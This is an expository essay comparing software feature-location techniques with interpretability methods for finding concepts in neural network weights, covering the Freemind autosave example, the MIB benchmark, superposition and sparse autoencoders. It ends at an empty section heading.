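# Can software feature-location methods find where a neural network stores a concept in its weights?

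## The same search problem in code and in weights

Feature location is the software engineering task of finding the code that implements a given function of a program. A large program has thousands of routines, and the code for one function tends to be spread across several of them, mixed with code that does other things. People who study trained neural networks have a similar task. A language model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", writes working Python and turns down some requests. It does this using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Since no one chose these numbers by hand, it isn't known in advance which of them matter for the capital of France.

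Can the methods that software engineers developed for finding features in code help find concepts in a network's weights? *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. The field's goals include watching AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and editing a network's weights to change its behaviour, and both are easier for someone who knows where to look. Software engineers have been working on their version of this search for much longer. *Feature Location in Source Code* (Dit, Revelle and colleagues) surveys 89 articles on it that appeared between November 1992 and February 2011.

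*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability research, likens understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which is machine code that usually lacks the comments and most of the names from the source code. Feature location is a narrower task than understanding a whole network, and it has its own history.

### Feature location

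Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster gave the classic statement of the software problem in their 1993 paper, *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*. They argue that a person understands a program when they can relate its structures to what people know about the world. For example, a person could describe part of an airline booking system by saying that it reserves an airline seat, or by restating its code: if the requested seat is available, reserve it for this customer. The second description is exact enough for a compiler to process, but maintainers think in terms of the first. The concept assignment problem is the task of discovering such human concepts and assigning them to the code that implements them.

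Some concepts, such as sorting or numerical integration, are algorithms that a tool can recognise from the pattern of operations. Reserving an airline seat is harder to recognise because the operations on numbers and arrays don't refer to airlines. Biggerstaff and his co-authors conclude that, outside a small domain, no algorithm can identify the human concept from the code with complete confidence. Programmers identify such concepts by gathering clues, and in a large unfamiliar program they start with data names, function names and comments. Weights have no names or comments, so anyone searching them for a concept lacks these first clues.

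*A Survey of Feature Location Techniques* (Rubin and Chechik) adopts a tidier form of the problem from Rajlich and Chen, in which a concept has a name, an intension (the explanation of what the name means) and an extension (the set of artifacts that realise it). Locating a concept means going from its intension to its extension. *Intensions are a key to program comprehension* (Rajlich, 2009) adds that extensions are present in the program but intensions are usually missing, so maintainers have to recover them. A trained network is an extreme case because its weights contain whatever realises the concept, but no designer ever had an intension for any part of them.

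Definitions of feature location differ in how much of the extension the searcher must find. Dit and colleagues define it as identifying an initial location in the source code where a programmer can make the first change. They treat working out what else the change affects as a separate activity, impact analysis. Rubin and Chechik want the whole extension. The difference matters for networks too, since a single neuron related to Paris is likely to be much easier to find than everything that produces the answer.

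In aspect mining, the searcher looks for any functions that are spread across many parts of the code, without starting from a particular one, so that each can be gathered into its own place. Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar distinction within interpretability, though they don't use the software terms. Reverse engineering, as they use the term, means breaking a network into components and then working out what each one does. Concept-based interpretability means starting with a concept and looking for the components that correspond to it. On this reading, concept-based interpretability is the counterpart of feature location, and reverse engineering is closer to aspect mining.

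### The autosave example

Rubin and Chechik illustrate their survey of twenty-four techniques with one small example, which makes the techniques easy to compare. The example comes from Freemind, an open-source Java program for drawing mind maps, which are diagrams of ideas around a central word. Freemind automatically saves the open map at set intervals. The concept to locate is this "automatic save file" function, and the example involves eight methods (named routines that each belong to a class).

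| No. | Method | What it does | Part of autosave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `doAutomaticSave.run()` | Runs when the timer goes off, and calls 3 | Yes |
| 2 | `doAutomaticSave` constructor | Builds the timed save job | Yes |
| 3 | `MindMapMapModel.saveInternal` | Performs the save | Yes |
| 4 | `MindMapMapModel` constructor | Reads the autosave settings and puts the job on the timer's queue | Yes |
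| 5 | `FreeMindNodeModel.save` | General saving step that 3 calls | No |
| 6 | A further `save` method | General saving step that 5 calls | No |
| 7 | `MindMapMapModel.save(File)` | Saves at the user's command, by calling 3 | No |
| 8 | `MindMapController.actionPerformed` | Handles the user's command, and calls 7 | No |

The chain starts when Freemind builds its model of a map. Method 4 looks up how often to save, how many temporary files to keep and where to put them. It then creates the job with method 2 and passes the job to a timer. The timer later runs method 1, which calls method 3. Methods 7 and 8 belong to the ordinary save command. Method 8 also calls twenty-four other methods, none of them related to autosave.

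Automatic saving can't happen without methods 5 and 6, because method 3 calls 5 and 5 calls 6. Rubin and Chechik exclude them because any kind of save would need them, so they aren't specific to automatic saving. But they include method 3, which manual saving also uses. The gold set of four methods (the units accepted as the right answer) therefore depends partly on a judgement about how specific to automatic saving a method must be.

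Programmers disagree about which code belongs to a feature. In *An Empirical Study of the Concept Assignment Problem*, Robillard, Shepherd and colleagues (2007) asked three people to mark the methods and fields that belong to autosave in a version of Freemind with 5,388 methods. They marked 10, 3 and 14 elements, and only two elements appeared on all three lists.

Autosave also has two properties that make it harder for some kinds of search to find. No user command triggers it, so anyone who wants to watch it run has to arrange that another way. And method 4 never calls method 1 directly. The link between them passes through the timer's queue, so a search that follows calls from one method to the next may miss it. The names make autosave easier to find, though. Method 4 contains the comment "automatic save" and reads settings with names like `time_for_automatic_save`.

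### Scattering and tangling

Autosave code is fairly compact, but logging code, which records what a program is doing, usually is not. Gall's lecture slides, *Aspect-Oriented Programming*, mark the relevant lines in the source of Tomcat, a web server. The code that parses XML files fits in one module and the code that matches URL patterns fits in two, but the logging lines are scattered throughout the program. Logging can also be mixed with other code inside a single method. In Gall's example, a method that multiplies two fractions has a tracing call before the arithmetic to record entry to the method and another after it to record exit. Anyone reading the method for the arithmetic has to look past these calls, and collecting all the tracing code requires visiting every such method.

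*Do Crosscutting Concerns Cause Defects?* (Eaddy, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2008) defines a concept as scattered if it relates to more than one unit of the program, and as tangled if it shares at least one unit with another concept. By these definitions, autosave is scattered over four methods and tangled with manual saving at method 3.

Eaddy and colleagues believe that scattering is the norm in software. Rajlich and Wilde (2002), in *The Role of Concepts in Program Comprehension*, report a small case that supports this view, using ATAC, a test-coverage tool of about 10,000 lines in 24 C files. The investigators took 24 testable concepts from its user documentation and ran 77 test cases to mark the code for each concept. Nineteen concepts had marked code in two or more files, and four of those had it in eight or nine. Because the concepts came from the user documentation, the result does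 not depend on picking well-known cases of scattering such as logging, billing and error-checking, which Kiczales, Hilsdale and colleagues (2001) name in *Getting Started with AspectJ*.

Software engineers have already applied this vocabulary to neural networks. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) tries to extract a module for a single class from a network that sorts images into classes. The first step, "concern identification", keeps the nodes and connections that matter for that class and removes the rest. The resulting module assigns every input to its own class, because it no longer has the parts needed to recognize other classes. The second step, "tangling identification", therefore feeds in a limited number of images from the other classes and restores some of the removed nodes and connections. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network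 into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) does the same for networks that read a sequence step by step.

So recognising one class uses parts of the network that also serve the others, which is close to what Eaddy and colleagues mean by tangling. But an image class is easier to search for than some other concepts, because it has its own output and a searcher can work backwards from there. Knowledge that Paris is the capital of France and skill at Python have no outputs of their own.

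### What a transformer keeps in its weights

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it maintains a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream, computes an update and adds it back. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

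Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, or feed-forward, block. Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "is" in "The capital of France is", a head can bring in what earlier layers wrote at "France". The MLP block works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron computes

$$a=\sigma(w_{in}\cdot x+b)$$

and adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after some rescaling, $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ are the neuron's input and output weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a simple curve, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The more closely $x$ lines up with $w_{in}$, the more of $w_{out}$ goes into the stream. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that researchers still experiment on, has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons. It is tiny by current standards,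 and it already has nearly seven times as many neurons as Freemind has methods.

In this formula, $w_{in}$, $w_{out}$ and $b$ are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The vector $x$ and the number $a$ are activations, which exist only while the network runs and change with the input text. Weights are naturally compared to the text of a program, and activations to the values its variables take during a run. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) uses this comparison. In its experiments, a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper describes this task as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which replicates the work with Anthropic's model Claude, treats locating and editing specific computations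 inside weights as established practice.

A program skips most of its code on most runs. A manual save in Freemind, for example, never runs method 1. But a standard transformer computes every neuron's activation at every token, and only the size of the activation varies. (Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only some of their blocks, are a partial exception.) So a list of what ran, which is very useful for searching code, is nearly useless for searching a transformer unless it also records the size of each activation.

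"Storing a concept in the weights" can mean several things. Much interpretability work finds concepts in the activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual idea that a network represents a meaningful property of its input as a direction in activation space. If there is a direction for coffee, a vector that points further along it has more to do with coffee. Finding that direction shows how the network represents coffee while processing text about it, but doesn't show which weights produce the vector or which weights act on it afterwards.

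In the weights, the simplest candidate would be a neuron whose input weights match "capital" and "France" together and whose output weights raise the score of "Paris". The knowledge might instead be stored in a circuit, which *Unboxing the Black Box* defines as a subgraph of the network, made up of some of its nodes and the weighted connections between them. A circuit can span many layers, and no single weight in it has to be about France. Someone who looks for one neuron when the network uses a circuit may well find a neuron and overestimate its importance.

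### What the searcher has to go on

Code and weights offer a searcher almost opposite kinds of help.

| | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Programmers choose them, often for their meaning | None: a neuron has a layer and a number |
| Comments | Common, of uneven quality | None |
| Grouping | Files, classes and methods, often laid out by purpose | Layers, heads and neurons, whose numbers the designers set before training |
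| Connections | Explicit calls, mostly to a few named methods | Any unit can affect all later layers through the residual stream |
| History | Dated changes with messages | Snapshots from training, if the developer kept them |
| Authors | Sometimes still around to ask | None |
| Observation | Takes extra recording code, which slows the program | Every activation is open to inspection |
| Repeated runs | Take a scenario that sets off the function | Any text will do, and runs are cheap |
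| Intervention | Removing a method can stop the program compiling | Any weight or activation can take any value, and the network still runs |
| Gradients | Ordinary programs have none | One backward pass estimates how a small change to each weight would affect an output |

The right-hand column assumes that the searcher has the weights, which outsiders do not for most of the strongest commercial models.

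The upper rows favour code, but less than they seem to. Rajlich and Wilde point out that both a programmer's intuition and a plain text search depend heavily on hints from the original developers. ATAC had good hints. Most of the "function" concept was in `fdisp.c` and most of the "block" concept was in `bdisp.c`, so a maintainer who had seen the pattern once could guess the rest. After years of changes by different people, a program's vocabulary drifts and the hints become less reliable. Someone searching badly maintained code is therefore partly in the same position as someone searching a network.

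The grouping row doesn't show a bigger difficulty, which is that a network's components may be the wrong units to search for. A method in code is usually a sensible unit because a programmer wrote it to do something. Sharkey and colleagues report that neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

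Removing a part to see what changes is easier in a network than in code, but the result is harder to interpret. If you remove method 2 from Freemind, method 4 no longer compiles because it refers to method 2. Rubin and Chechik describe a technique, by Eaddy and others, that relies on this kind of dependency and treats whatever has to change when a piece is removed as probably related to that piece. A network with a neuron switched off raises no error and still produces an output, perhaps a worse one, so the experimenter has to decide which differences count.

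The loss of names remains the most serious objection. If Biggerstaff and his co-authors are right that formal structure alone rarely leads to a human concept, then finding one in weights, which are all formal structure, ought to be close to hopeless. But a searcher can supply the concept through the choice of inputs, by running a thousand sentences about capital cities and a thousand about something else through the network and comparing the activations. The network then needs no internal labels. Feature-location methods that analyze runs of a program should therefore transfer to networks more easily than methods that analyze the words in its source code, which will need some substitute for text.

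To find a concept in code or in weights, a researcher first defines the concept and what would count as finding it, then chooses which units to search. The researcher can narrow the search by comparing runs that use the concept with runs that do not, ranking units by their text, following dependencies from a known starting point, grouping units into modules, or splitting a network's weights into parts with one job each. The researcher then tests the resulting location by removing or editing it. Measuring how scattered and tangled the concept is makes little sense before this test.

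## Stating the concept and what would count as finding it

Rubin and Chechik could list the four autosave methods because they had read the code. Scoring a search technique properly takes gold sets for dozens or hundreds of functions, and software researchers usually get these from a project's records. When a developer fixes a bug or adds a function, the issue tracker keeps a description of the task and the version control system keeps the changes. Researchers use the description as the query and the changed methods as the gold set. Dit and colleagues released benchmarks of this kind for five Java programs. The largest, for the text editor jEdit, has 272 entries, which they made by matching issue numbers in commit messages to the methods each commit changed.

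### How software researchers score a search

Precision is the share of the returned methods that are in the gold set. Recall is the share of the gold set that the search returned. Suppose a search ranks the eight methods of the autosave example in the order 7, 1, 3, 8, 4, 5, 2, 6. The top four include methods 1 and 3, so at that cut-off precision and recall are both one half. The first correct method is at rank 2, which gives a reciprocal rank of 1/2. Average precision takes the precision at each rank where a correct method appears and averages the results:

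$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac12+\frac23+\frac35+\frac47\right)\approx 0.58$$

Razzaq, Le Gear and colleagues (2019) explain in *An empirical assessment of baseline feature location techniques* that the right measure depends on what the searcher wants. Someone about to start debugging needs one correct method to start from, so the rank of the first correct method matters. Someone estimating how much work it will take to change a function needs to find nearly all of its code, so recall and average precision matter. Finding nearly all of the code is harder, and Dit and colleagues describe a comparison by Revelle and Poshyvanyk in which none of the techniques did particularly well at it.

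The gold sets are unreliable. A patch records what one developer changed for one task. If a bug fix changed only two of the four autosave methods, a search that returned the other two would score zero despite being correct. A patch can also contain unrelated changes. Gold sets could come from programmers' judgments instead, but Robillard and colleagues found that programmers disagreed over autosave.

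Some benchmarks have a firmer basis for deciding which code belongs to a function. For Rhino, a JavaScript engine, Eaddy and colleagues counted a piece of code as part of a function if removing the function would require removing or changing that code. For ArgoUML, a diagram editor, a benchmark uses markers in the source that make the compiler leave out a function's code when someone builds the program without that function. These markers give exact boundaries, but only for functions that someone chose to make optional.

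Few researchers used shared benchmarks. Of the 58 papers in the survey by Dit and colleagues that present a technique, 22 compared it with an existing one and 3 used a benchmark that other researchers also used. Later work was no more consistent. Razzaq and colleagues cite a count of more than 60 measures, 272 programs and 235 benchmarks across 170 papers.

They then ran eight standard text-search techniques on twelve programs under the same conditions. Three of the eight implemented the same mathematical model and should have been interchangeable, but their average recall on the ArgoUML benchmark was 0.28, 0.23 and 0.19. The best of the three, built on the Lucene search library, won 94 of the 97 comparisons in which it differed significantly from the other two. Scores varied much more between programs than between implementations, so a good score on one program is weak evidence of how a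 technique will score on another.

### Why a network has no ready-made gold set

Someone searching a network for a concept can't ask an author or search through patches, and has at best snapshots from training. These are a poor substitute because a training step usually adjusts a large part of the weights at once, in response to a batch of text on many subjects, and there is no commit message to show which adjustment was for Paris.

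The rule used for Rhino seems to carry over best to neural networks, because it identifies what would have to be removed if a function were removed, and an experimenter can switch off any unit of a network. However, the people who applied the rule to Rhino could read the code and judge what each piece was for, while the experimenter can only observe how the output changes.

### Three meanings of "located"

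Researchers who say they have located a concept in a network may be making any of three claims. A representational claim is that a few units carry enough information to identify the concept. To test this, a researcher might record the activity of twenty neurons on many sentences and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those neurons alone whether a sentence is about the capital of France. A causal claim is that intervening on the units changes the model's behaviour in a predicted way, such as changing its answer from "Paris" to "Rome". An editability claim is that updating a small set of weights changes the concept however the question is worded, and leaves the model's other knowledge intact.

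The autosave example shows how code can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Freemind displayed the time of the last automatic save in its status bar. Users could then tell whether autosave had run, but deleting the code behind the display would leave autosave working, so that code would pass a representational test and fail a causal one. Deleting method 5, the general saving step, stops both automatic and manual saving, so method 5 passes a crude causal test even though it isn't specific to autosave. A programmer could also disable autosave without touching any of its four methods, by making method 5 ignore requests from the timer, so a successful edit can be little evidence of where autosave was.

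The same gaps exist in networks. A probe can show that information is available without showing that the model uses it. An intervention on activations shows that they affect the output during a run, but experiments on factual recall have found that the layer with the largest effect is often not the best one to edit. A successful edit may override the concept downstream of where the network computes it.

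Even a positive causal result doesn't show that the location is the only one. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies Mamba-2, a language model that carries a running state from token to token in place of a transformer's attention. A probe picked out about 5% of the heads in the larger model as specialists in the marker that opens a text, and ablating them had a large effect on the model's predictions. Ablating a second set, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had an effect at least as large. A developer who stopped after a similar first result in software would have found a real starting point and mistaken it for all of the feature's code. In the older Mamba-1, where the units were single channels, the probe's choice matched the causal effect more cleanly.

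### What to write down before searching

Because so much depends on these choices, a searcher should fix them in writing before looking at any results. For the capital of France, the specification could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs that express the concept | "The capital of France is", plus several rewordings |
| Matched controls | "The capital of Italy is" and "The currency of France is" |
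| Kind of unit | MLP neurons |
| Number allowed | 20 of the 36,864 in GPT-2 small |
| Measure | How far the score of "Paris" falls relative to "Rome" when the chosen neurons take the values they have on the sentence about Italy |
| Kind of claim | Causal |

The rewordings are there because a search on one sentence may find units that respond to its phrasing. Without the control sentence about Italy, the search could return neurons for capital cities in general, and without the one about currency, it could return neurons for anything French.

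The choice of control also determines how specific to autosave a method must be, which Rubin and Chechik had to decide by judgement. Methods 3, 5 and 6 all look like part of autosave when the control is a run in which nothing is saved, but none of them do when the control is a manual save, because a manual save runs them too.

In *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the control input largely defines the task. One of their test sentences is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". If the control swaps in a random name, the search finds what makes the model prefer "Mary" to a random name, which is different from what makes it produce "Mary" at all.

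The limit on the number of units also needs a counting rule, so that a search over neurons can be compared with a search over attention heads. MIB applies the same somewhat arbitrary rule to everyone. It counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, and one dimension of the component's output vector as the corresponding fraction of those connections.

### Networks with planted answers

Researchers can work around the missing gold set by building a network whose mechanism they know in advance. Small networks of this kind are also the usual first test for parameter decomposition. Mueller and colleagues, following an earlier collection called InterpBench, trained a model to solve the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had specified. Since they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could directly score how well a method found them. Their score is the chance that a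 connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's parts do and how they connect. It notes that existing benchmarks, including MIB, score only whether a method finds the circuit. That gap matters less to someone who starts with a named concept, though an explanation would help show that the units found belong to that concept and not to a closely related one.

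Another approach is to damage a working network on purpose and ask a searcher to find the damage. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) does this in part of WEBench, a benchmark in which a language model works directly on the weights of small networks. In the diagnosis tasks, the language model has to report a fault's location, type or size. One task is to work out which groups of labels someone merged when fine-tuning a photo classifier. In these tasks, the language model may run the network at most 50 times and may not train anything. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani checked each problem for leaks and made sure that blind guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

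OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 108 of the 121 diagnosis problems (89%), a strong result for searching weights with almost no traces. Across the whole benchmark, though, 241 of its 243 failures were on networks whose weights came from training on data, and it solved every problem in which the weights alone determined the answer. Planted faults are also easier to specify than concepts. Most of the diagnosis problems give the statistical assumptions needed to identify the fault, but nobody can list the forms that "Paris is the capital of France" might take in a language model.

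### Scoring circuits by behaviour

For ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, MIB replaces the gold set with a test of behaviour. Its circuit track uses four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by today's standards. A search method proposes a circuit, and the evaluators give everything outside it the activations from a control input. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still behave as before. The measure is

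$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the control's answer, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with nothing intact. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

A circuit containing the whole network would reach 1, so Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ at a range of sizes, starting from 0.1% of the connections. One summary score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 across sizes, where 0 is best. Another is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, which rewards circuits that help the model with the task. Computing $f$ at several sizes resembles checking recall at several cut-offs, except that no individual unit counts as right or wrong. The Mamba-2 result suggests that two nearly separate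 circuits could both score well.

Random circuits had a distance of about 0.7. The best overall method, which uses gradients to estimate how important each connection is, had a distance of 0.03 for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task and 0.22 for Llama-3.1 on the harder science questions.

Directly swapping the value on each connection and measuring the effect did even better on GPT-2, at 0.02. But on the network with the planted circuit it scored 0.28, the worst of all the methods and well below guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately when several may work together. Whatever the cause, a method can closely match a model's behaviour in one network and fail to recover a known mechanism in another.

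*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. Only three teams entered the circuit track, with eight methods in total. Combining several scoring methods improved results, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign between data samples.

Their results also show, as the twelve Java programs did, that a method can do well in one case and poorly in another. One entry, which scores whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Another had a distance of 0.08 or less on eight combinations of task and model but 0.45 on the ninth, where a standard method had 0.13.

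This track also leaves the search fairly coarse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which uses the track to test a newer way of estimating importance, notes that MIB's circuits connect attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A good score therefore doesn't show which of the thousands of neurons in a block matter.

### Scoring a single concept

MIB's other track is closer to feature location because it starts from a named concept. The searcher proposes a procedure that the model might be following and says where the model stores one of the procedure's intermediate quantities. For example, a person adding 17 + 25 would carry a 1, while 30 + 47 has nothing to carry. If the searcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the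 percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. This track also includes questions about the country, continent and language of a city.

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up a hidden vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples of the concept to train a set of directions for it, did best. SAE latents did no better than the plain dimensions of the vector (called neurons in the paper, but different from the MLP neurons described earlier). For the answer to the easier science questions in Gemma-2, plain dimensions scored 82% on average across layers and SAE latents 70%. For the carried digit in the same model, the scores were 33% and 32%.

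This is a disappointing result for SAEs, which are meant to provide better units than the network's own. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the same procedure chose the relevant latents and the relevant dimensions. But it used published SAEs trained on general text, so other SAEs might do better.

Replacing the entire vector at the best layer scored 100% for the answer to the science questions, because it copies everything, including the answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the location is narrow, unless the location's size is limited. For the carried digit in Llama-3.1, even DAS reached only 66% at its best layer. The search may have failed, or the model may not add by carrying. A failed search for autosave in Freemind doesn't raise the same doubt, because autosave is known to exist.

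*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports newer results. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), sorts activations into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it. These are its scores, next to the earlier methods:

| Model | Concept | SAE latents | Plain dimensions | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | Continent | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
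| Gemma-2 | Language | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2 | Country | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 | Position of the answer | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Continent | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Language | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Country | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Position of the answer | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beats SAE latents in every row, and it slightly beats DAS on continents, even though it learns its regions without supervision on the concept. Plain dimensions beat SAE latents in six of the eight rows.

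The best unit also seems to depend on the concept. When the experimenters restricted MFA to the centres of its regions in Gemma-2, its scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but its score for the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39%.

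## Choosing the units to search

The gold set for autosave lists methods, but it could have listed classes or single statements. The granularity of a search is the size of the pieces it returns. In code, the searcher chooses among levels of units that programmers wrote, and the larger units have names. Researchers disagree about what the pieces of a network are, which is the main difference between the two searches.

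### Granularity in code

Autosave is located in just two classes, `doAutomaticSave` and `MindMapMapModel`, but `MindMapMapModel` also contains method 7, the manual save. Files can also mix code for different concepts. ATAC's 24 files average about 400 lines each, so a programmer who has found the right file still has a lot to read, and much of it may be unrelated to the concept.

Searching over statements can locate a feature more exactly than searching over methods. In Gall's fraction example, a search over methods can only return the whole multiplication method or miss it, while a search over statements can pick out the two tracing calls. But a program has far more statements than methods, and most statements contain few words for a text search to match. A line such as `return result;` also means little out of context. Programmers who disagree about which methods belong to autosave would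 probably disagree even more about which lines do.

Methods are a reasonable compromise. They have names, they are long enough to contain some vocabulary, and they are usually short enough to read.

The size of the unit also affects the scores. If a concept is in one of ATAC's files, a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of finding it. A random guess among Freemind's 5,388 methods has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one of the four autosave methods. So researchers can't fairly compare a score for files with a score for methods.

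A poor choice of unit does a programmer fairly little harm, because the units nest. Every statement belongs to one method and every method to one class, so a programmer who has found the right class can then search inside it.

### Candidate units in a network

A transformer has levels too, and researchers have added others on top. These are the main candidates, with their numbers in GPT-2 small:

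| Unit | Number | Where it comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or MLP block | 24 | The architecture | Each block does a great many jobs |
| Attention head | 144 | The architecture | A head often responds to several unrelated things |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | The architecture | It may mix concepts, and attention has no neurons |
| SAE latent | As many as the researcher chooses | A second network, trained afterwards | It only approximates the activations, and another training run may give different latents |

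Blocks are easy to search because there are few of them. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, however. Switching off a block may stop the model from naming the capital of France, but it also disables everything else those neurons do.

Neurons nest inside blocks much as methods nest inside files. SAE latents don't fit into this hierarchy, because a latent is a direction that can involve every neuron in a layer. Finding the right latent may therefore not narrow the search to a short list of neurons, and the latent itself isn't part of the model's weights.

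### How a network could store more concepts than it has neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because of superposition. Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to store three concepts: coffee, Paris and Python. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{coffee}=(1,\,0)\qquad \text{Paris}=(-0.5,\,0.87)\qquad \text{Python}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The network stores several concepts at once by adding their vectors. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of the summed vector with that concept's direction.

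| Concepts present | Stored vector | Coffee reading | Paris reading | Python reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coffee and Paris | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, because the Paris and Python readings change even though the text has nothing to do with either. If the next step turns negative numbers into zero, as many neurons do, only the coffee reading is left. With two concepts present, the network still identifies the right pair, though at half strength. With all three, it can't identify any of them. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

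Neither dimension represents only one concept. The first is 1 for coffee and −0.5 for the other two, so searching dimension by dimension would find a unit that reacts to all three. Real networks have more dimensions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by only about 0.04, so a network could fit in many more than 768 directions with little interference.

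The 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that training can produce this arrangement. Its small networks had only two dimensions in which to store five properties of their input. When the properties were usually all present, a network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each property was rare, networks stored more than two, although the properties then interfered with one another.

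Whether large language models do the same is harder to establish. The usual evidence is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. But *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for this observation. For example, a network with two neurons could store two concepts in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough dimensions to give each concept its own.

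*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives another example. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and it reads four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind's next word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, is $\frac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two kinds of text, even though there are no overlapping directions. An SAE couldn't separate those two kinds here either, because the neuron has the same value for both.

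### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network does use superposition, the better units would be the directions themselves, and an SAE is an attempt to recover them. It takes in an activation vector $x$, computes a strength $f_i$ for each of its latents, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)\qquad\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$. Training adjusts $W_e$, the constants and the directions to reduce

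$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Training changes the SAE but not the language model. Given vectors like those in the table, an ideal SAE with three latents would learn the three directions. On text about coffee and nothing else, only the coffee latent would be active.

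Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of the transformer's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The latents were much easier for a person to interpret, with a median score of 12 on a 14-point scale, compared with 0 for the neurons.

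For any piece of text, an SAE returns a short list of active latents and their strengths. The latents have no names, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate each one and write a label.

### Problems with SAE latents

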